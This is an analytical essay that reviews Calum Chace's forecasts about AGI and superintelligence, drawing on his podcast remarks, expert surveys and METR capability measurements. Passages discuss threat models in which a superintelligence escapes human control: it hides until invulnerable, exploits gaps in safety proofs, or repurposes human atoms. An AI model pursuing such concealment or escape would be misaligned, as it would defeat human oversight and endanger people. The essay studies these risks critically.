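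The podcast's host, Gus Docker, objected that people choose to develop AI and could choose not to. Governments have cooperated on nuclear weapons and some emissions. Chace agreed that they could in principle choose not to develop AI, but he thought it would take a disaster like Chernobyl to persuade them, and that some would refuse even then.

In the first edition, Chace hoped for a "Sputnik moment", a clear sign that AGI was close, which would get governments to pay attention. People could then ban further research if they hadn't yet worked out how to make AGI safe. He later expected self-driving cars to provide the shock, and then GPT-4, but neither did.

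Chace compares controlling a superintelligence to an ant trying to control a human. He argues that we would have to restrain it forever, though it might eventually be a trillion times smarter than us and we usually don't know what we want. He said mathematical proofs that a machine will behave might work for an AI that runs a nuclear power station, but not for everything in society. Docker added that a hostile AI would act in exactly the areas the proofs didn't cover.

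Docker still found "impossible" too pessimistic, and he was right. Chace gives good reasons to think that we couldn't restrain a superintelligence indefinitely against its will. His case that we can't influence what it wants is weaker, because we would design the superintelligence, and the comparison with ants and humans leaves that out.

Chace favours celebration mainly because he can't see why a superintelligence would bother to kill us. He argues that it would make itself invulnerable before revealing itself, so we would be no threat, and that it would have the whole universe available to it. He thinks it unlikely that it would regard us as a virus or fear that we would build a rival.

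This leaves out the motive Chace had stressed to Roell ten years earlier. The paperclip machine doesn't hate or fear anybody, and the size of the universe wouldn't protect us, because the machine would try to turn the rest of it into paperclips too. Later in the podcast he quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the danger, in which the machine has better uses for our atoms, but he didn't explain why this was less likely than celebration.

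### Conscious machines

Until recently, Chace thought people could not influence which of these two futures they got. He changed his mind after reading a statement by the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, a think tank founded by the AI researcher Joscha Bach. The institute argues that we probably can't control machines much smarter than us forever, so our best chance may be to make sure they are conscious. A conscious machine would know what suffering and joy are like, so it might feel empathy for us.

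In an undated interview for a New York think tank, Chace argues that if we tell a machine that we are conscious and that this gives us moral value, it will know what we mean only if it is conscious too. Otherwise it will understand us only in an abstract, academic way. He still thinks the machines, not people, will determine the outcome, but that nudging them towards consciousness might improve the odds.

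Chace admits that a conscious superintelligence might despise us even more, or might consider consciousness a curse and take ours away as a kindness. His own example of the chimpanzees also counts against him. Humans are conscious, and most of us believe that chimpanzees are too, but chimpanzees still have no say in their future.

"Conscious" can also mean several things. *Mindplex's Conscious AI* lists six characteristics that people might take as signs of consciousness, each with different consequences in a superintelligence. Chace's argument requires a machine that can feel and also cares about the feelings of others, but a machine might feel without caring about others.

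Nobody knows how to check for either. Docker pointed out that we can't tell whether a test for consciousness works, because we have no independent way to find out which machines are conscious. Chace agreed that this was a big problem, but hoped that researchers would eventually find signs of consciousness that most scientists could accept. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) is less hopeful, and argues in *AI and Consciousness* that experts don't know whether AI systems will be conscious and that society won't know either.

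Chace worries that, if the plan works, people may enslave, torture and kill conscious machines without noticing. He calls this "mind crime", a term he takes from Bostrom. In Bostrom's chapter, the AI is usually the one that commits the crime, and it might do so by simulating human minds to study them and then destroying them. Docker suggested securing our own survival first and treating machines well afterwards. Chace hopes that empathy will help with both.

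He also has a professional interest in the idea, as a co-founder and the chief marketing officer of Conscium, a company that studies machine consciousness. Its chief executive, Daniel Hulme, founded it in 2024, according to AI Magazine (2026). Conscium wants experts to agree on markers of consciousness and to debate whether anyone should build conscious machines. Chace told Docker that the company can't make money by selling such machines, because that would be slavery. Its first commercial business is testing AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, to check that they do what they are supposed to and nothing else.

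### How today's models get their goals

In 2015 Chace told Roell that people would "certainly program" the first goals of an AGI. Developers instead train today's language models to predict enormous amounts of text, and then train them further on examples of good behaviour or by rewarding the answers they prefer. This training adjusts billions of numbers, none of which is a programmed goal such as making people happy.

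This makes the example with the coffins look a little old-fashioned. A modern language model can explain why people wouldn't want to spend eternity in a straitjacket, but it may still not act in line with what people want. Developers can't open the model and read its goals, so they have to judge from its behaviour, and from partial evidence about what happens inside it, whether it has learned the right ones. Researchers call this unsolved problem *alignment*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole.

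## How the dates have held up by December 2026

Only one of the forecasts that Chace made or passed on in 2015 has reached its date. In November of that year he told Roell that Geoffrey Hinton expected the first computers with common sense within ten years. Chace himself thought that machines would take most jobs by about 2045, that AGI was possible between 2055 and 2095, and that superintelligence was quite likely by the end of the century. Even Kurzweil's date of 2029, which Chace considered too early, is more than two years away.

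*Surviving AI* is harder to score. Chace wrote in the post introducing it to Danaylov's readers that the book argues we face "the possibility" of two singularities in the next few decades. That claim would still be true if neither happened. So for everything except Hinton's forecast, we can only ask whether the evidence since 2015 makes Chace's dates look too early or too late.

### Common sense by 2025

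Hinton made his forecast in May 2015, in an interview for The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015). He was working at Google on what he called thought vectors. A program gives each word a list of numbers that places it in a space of meanings. Arithmetic on these numbers gives surprisingly sensible results. For example, subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris and adding those for Italy gives Rome. Hinton wanted to represent whole thoughts this way, and believed programs that could do so would come close to human reasoning and logic. "Basically, they'll have common sense," he said. He also expected people to chat with computers for fun and grow attached to them, though he thought irony would take longer.

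By this description, Hinton was right, because chatbots could hold a natural conversation and reason about everyday matters well before May 2025. As for attachment, Chace told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he got emails every day from people who were sure GPT-4 was alive and suffering.

But common sense usually also means avoiding mistakes that no sensible person would make, and AI models still make some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and when Kelly and colleagues checked whether models were right consistently, across the variants and across repeated attempts, the best five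 averaged only 86%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The test is also harder than everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while only 16 of the 544 questions were classed as commonsense and physical reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, shows the same weakness in vision. Misreading images is a real failing, but not quite the one Hinton was talking about.

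On text, the gap between people and models has nearly closed. SimpleBench is a test of trick questions and problems about space, time and social situations. Nine people with no special knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 81.9%. The test's makers have now crossed out the claim on their website that people outperform every model. Nine people are too few to show which side is ahead, but a lead this small would hardly matter.

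Chace seems to have the stricter meaning in mind. In the podcast, released two months after Hinton's ten years were up, Chace said common sense might be among the last abilities machines acquire. Hinton's forecast was correct in the sense Hinton gave it and nearly correct in the stricter one.

### How close the models are to AGI

As of December 2026, no AI system can do every cognitive task a human can, so AGI in Chace's sense hasn't arrived. But progress has been fast enough that 2055 now looks late as the earliest date for it.

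METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours in January 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, reached about 12. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast but becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If they kept doubling at that rate from 12 hours, models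 would complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, before the end of 2028.

This calculation has the same weakness as Chace's walk to the Moon, since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. The measurements are also imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that it has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a human. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this prediction was much too conservative.

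A more serious limitation is that the long tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers improve models by rewarding them for success, a method called reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can mark the answers, as in coding and mathematics. METR therefore also tried some tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

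The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but he thought researchers had much more work to do to understand the matter fully. Two tasks are weak evidence about judgment in general, though their results agree.

In mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, models have done much better. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. By November, Kelly and colleagues had cited two bigger results in their introduction: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with AI's help, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Navier–Stokes and the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which follows from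 the generalized one, are both Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize.

Few AI researchers had expected this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The respondents gave only six tasks less than an even chance within ten years, and solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of them. The Lean formalization that Kelly and colleagues cite came three years after the survey.

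These impressive proofs don't show when AGI will arrive, because by Chace's definition it arrives only when machines have gained the last of the abilities it requires. A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't reliably count steaming mugs would not be an AGI. If judgment turns out to be much harder to train than mathematics, AGI could still be decades away.

But today's models do undermine Chace's best reason for choosing later dates than Kurzweil, the complexity of the brain, because engineers built them without copying neurons in any detail. Chace's own comparison with flight had allowed for this, and it has held up better than his dates.

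### What the experts expect now

Expert forecasts have also moved, though unevenly. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, repeating questions from surveys in 2016 and 2022. The table compares the results with those of Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey and of one that the Forecasting Research Institute carried out in April and May 2026.

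| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---:|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human jobs, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

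The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, so the researchers answering the last one had seen what it could do.

We can't read the whole table as a history of changing opinion, because the definitions differ so much. The 21-year gap between the 2013 and 2016 surveys doesn't mean that experts pushed their forecasts back by that much. Müller and Bostrom asked about most jobs, while the later surveys asked about every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. Chace's AGI lies somewhere in between, since it has to manage every cognitive task but doesn't have to do physical work or be cheap.

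Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than a decade of progress does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, and the combined answer was 2040, 17 years away. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was by certain fixed dates, and those answers implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The figure of 2047 combines the two.

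The researchers also asked a separate group of similar experts when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the 2047 date for every *task*. This makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues considered several explanations but couldn't account for the gap. Quoting only 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI therefore leaves out a much later answer to nearly the same question.

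The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has the most recent figures. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, chose 2047.

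These probabilities assume that AGI comes this century. Multiplying them by the 80% chance that it does gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The calculation is rough, because it combines medians from different questions, but it implies that AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s, just inside the range that Chace gave Roell in 2015. Judged by this panel's forecasts, his dates have held up rather well.

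The panel may be too cautious, though. The institute also asked for the length of software task that models could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert guessed 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. The survey also predates the autumn's results in mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none is especially reliable.

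### Chace's own revisions

Chace began to change his mind in 2023. Soon after the release of GPT-4, Wood asked him on their podcast whether he had revised his ideas about the two singularities. The notes to the episode, London Futurists' *GPT-4 and the Two Singularities*, include the new views that human intelligence now seems easier to replicate than people had thought and that the technological singularity might come before the economic one. In 2015 Chace had expected the economic singularity to come "well before" the technological one.

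By July 2025 Chace was leaning back towards his original order, in which jobs go before superintelligence arrives, but he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he goes round in circles on this. A machine might need every human ability to do every human job, in which case superintelligence would arrive at the same time as the end of paid work, or even earlier. But people are social and emotional animals as well as workers, so a machine could do everything we do for money without matching us in everything else. He said of the gap, "it might be five minutes. It might be 10 years."

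Another 2023 episode, London Futurists' *A defence of human uniqueness*, discussed "Calum's rule" about technology forecasts that omit timing. Chace doesn't seem to have named a year for AGI since then. He came closest in a September 2025 article for Forbes, where he called 2040 "a very reasonable possibility" for the economic singularity and expected a few years between that and superintelligence (Chace, 2025). He noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested the economic singularity might come this decade, but he thought this was too soon because people are slow to change how they work.

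If superintelligence follows a few years after 2040, it will arrive about a decade before the start of Chace's 2015 range for AGI. His date for jobs has moved only slightly, from 2045 at the latest to around 2040. The interval between the two events has shrunk much more, from at least ten years, and possibly fifty, in his 2015 forecasts to a few years now.

Chace also now uses "AGI" more strictly. In the podcast he described it as "just a word for that barrier" between the world before superintelligence and the world after it. He dismissed as nonsense the idea that a machine is an AGI if it can do most of what a physics professor can do. So AI companies could announce AGI next year and Chace might still disagree.

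### "We have time"

In 2015 Chace assured Roell that we had time to make AI safe, "certainly before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives". If AGI couldn't come before 2055, researchers had 40 years to do so and would still have 29 left. His 2025 dates leave perhaps 15 or 20 years before superintelligence.

The word "certainly" was a mistake even if the dates were reasonable. If the work on safety did need until 2055, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a nearly even chance that AGI would come first. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

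Superintelligence may arrive some time after AGI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within 30 years. But Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly right.

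AI has started to speed up AI research. METR studied this effect at Anthropic, which gave it unusual access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, reports METR's findings that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that unexpected bottlenecks could appear.

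Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping its competitors. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. A doubling is still well short of an intelligence explosion, and the same tools could speed up safety research. But Chace's reassurance depended on AGI being at least four decades away, and these figures make it less convincing.

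In the podcast, Chace didn't argue that a few more decades would be enough to bring superintelligence under control, because he now thinks lasting control is impossible. He suggested that people might be able to verify every process in society mathematically once they had a superintelligence to help them, "but of course, by that point, it's too late".

His newer hope is that conscious machines would treat us kindly, but fulfilling it would also take time. Chace says there are about 80 theories of how consciousness arises, and that the debate about whether to build conscious machines hasn't started.
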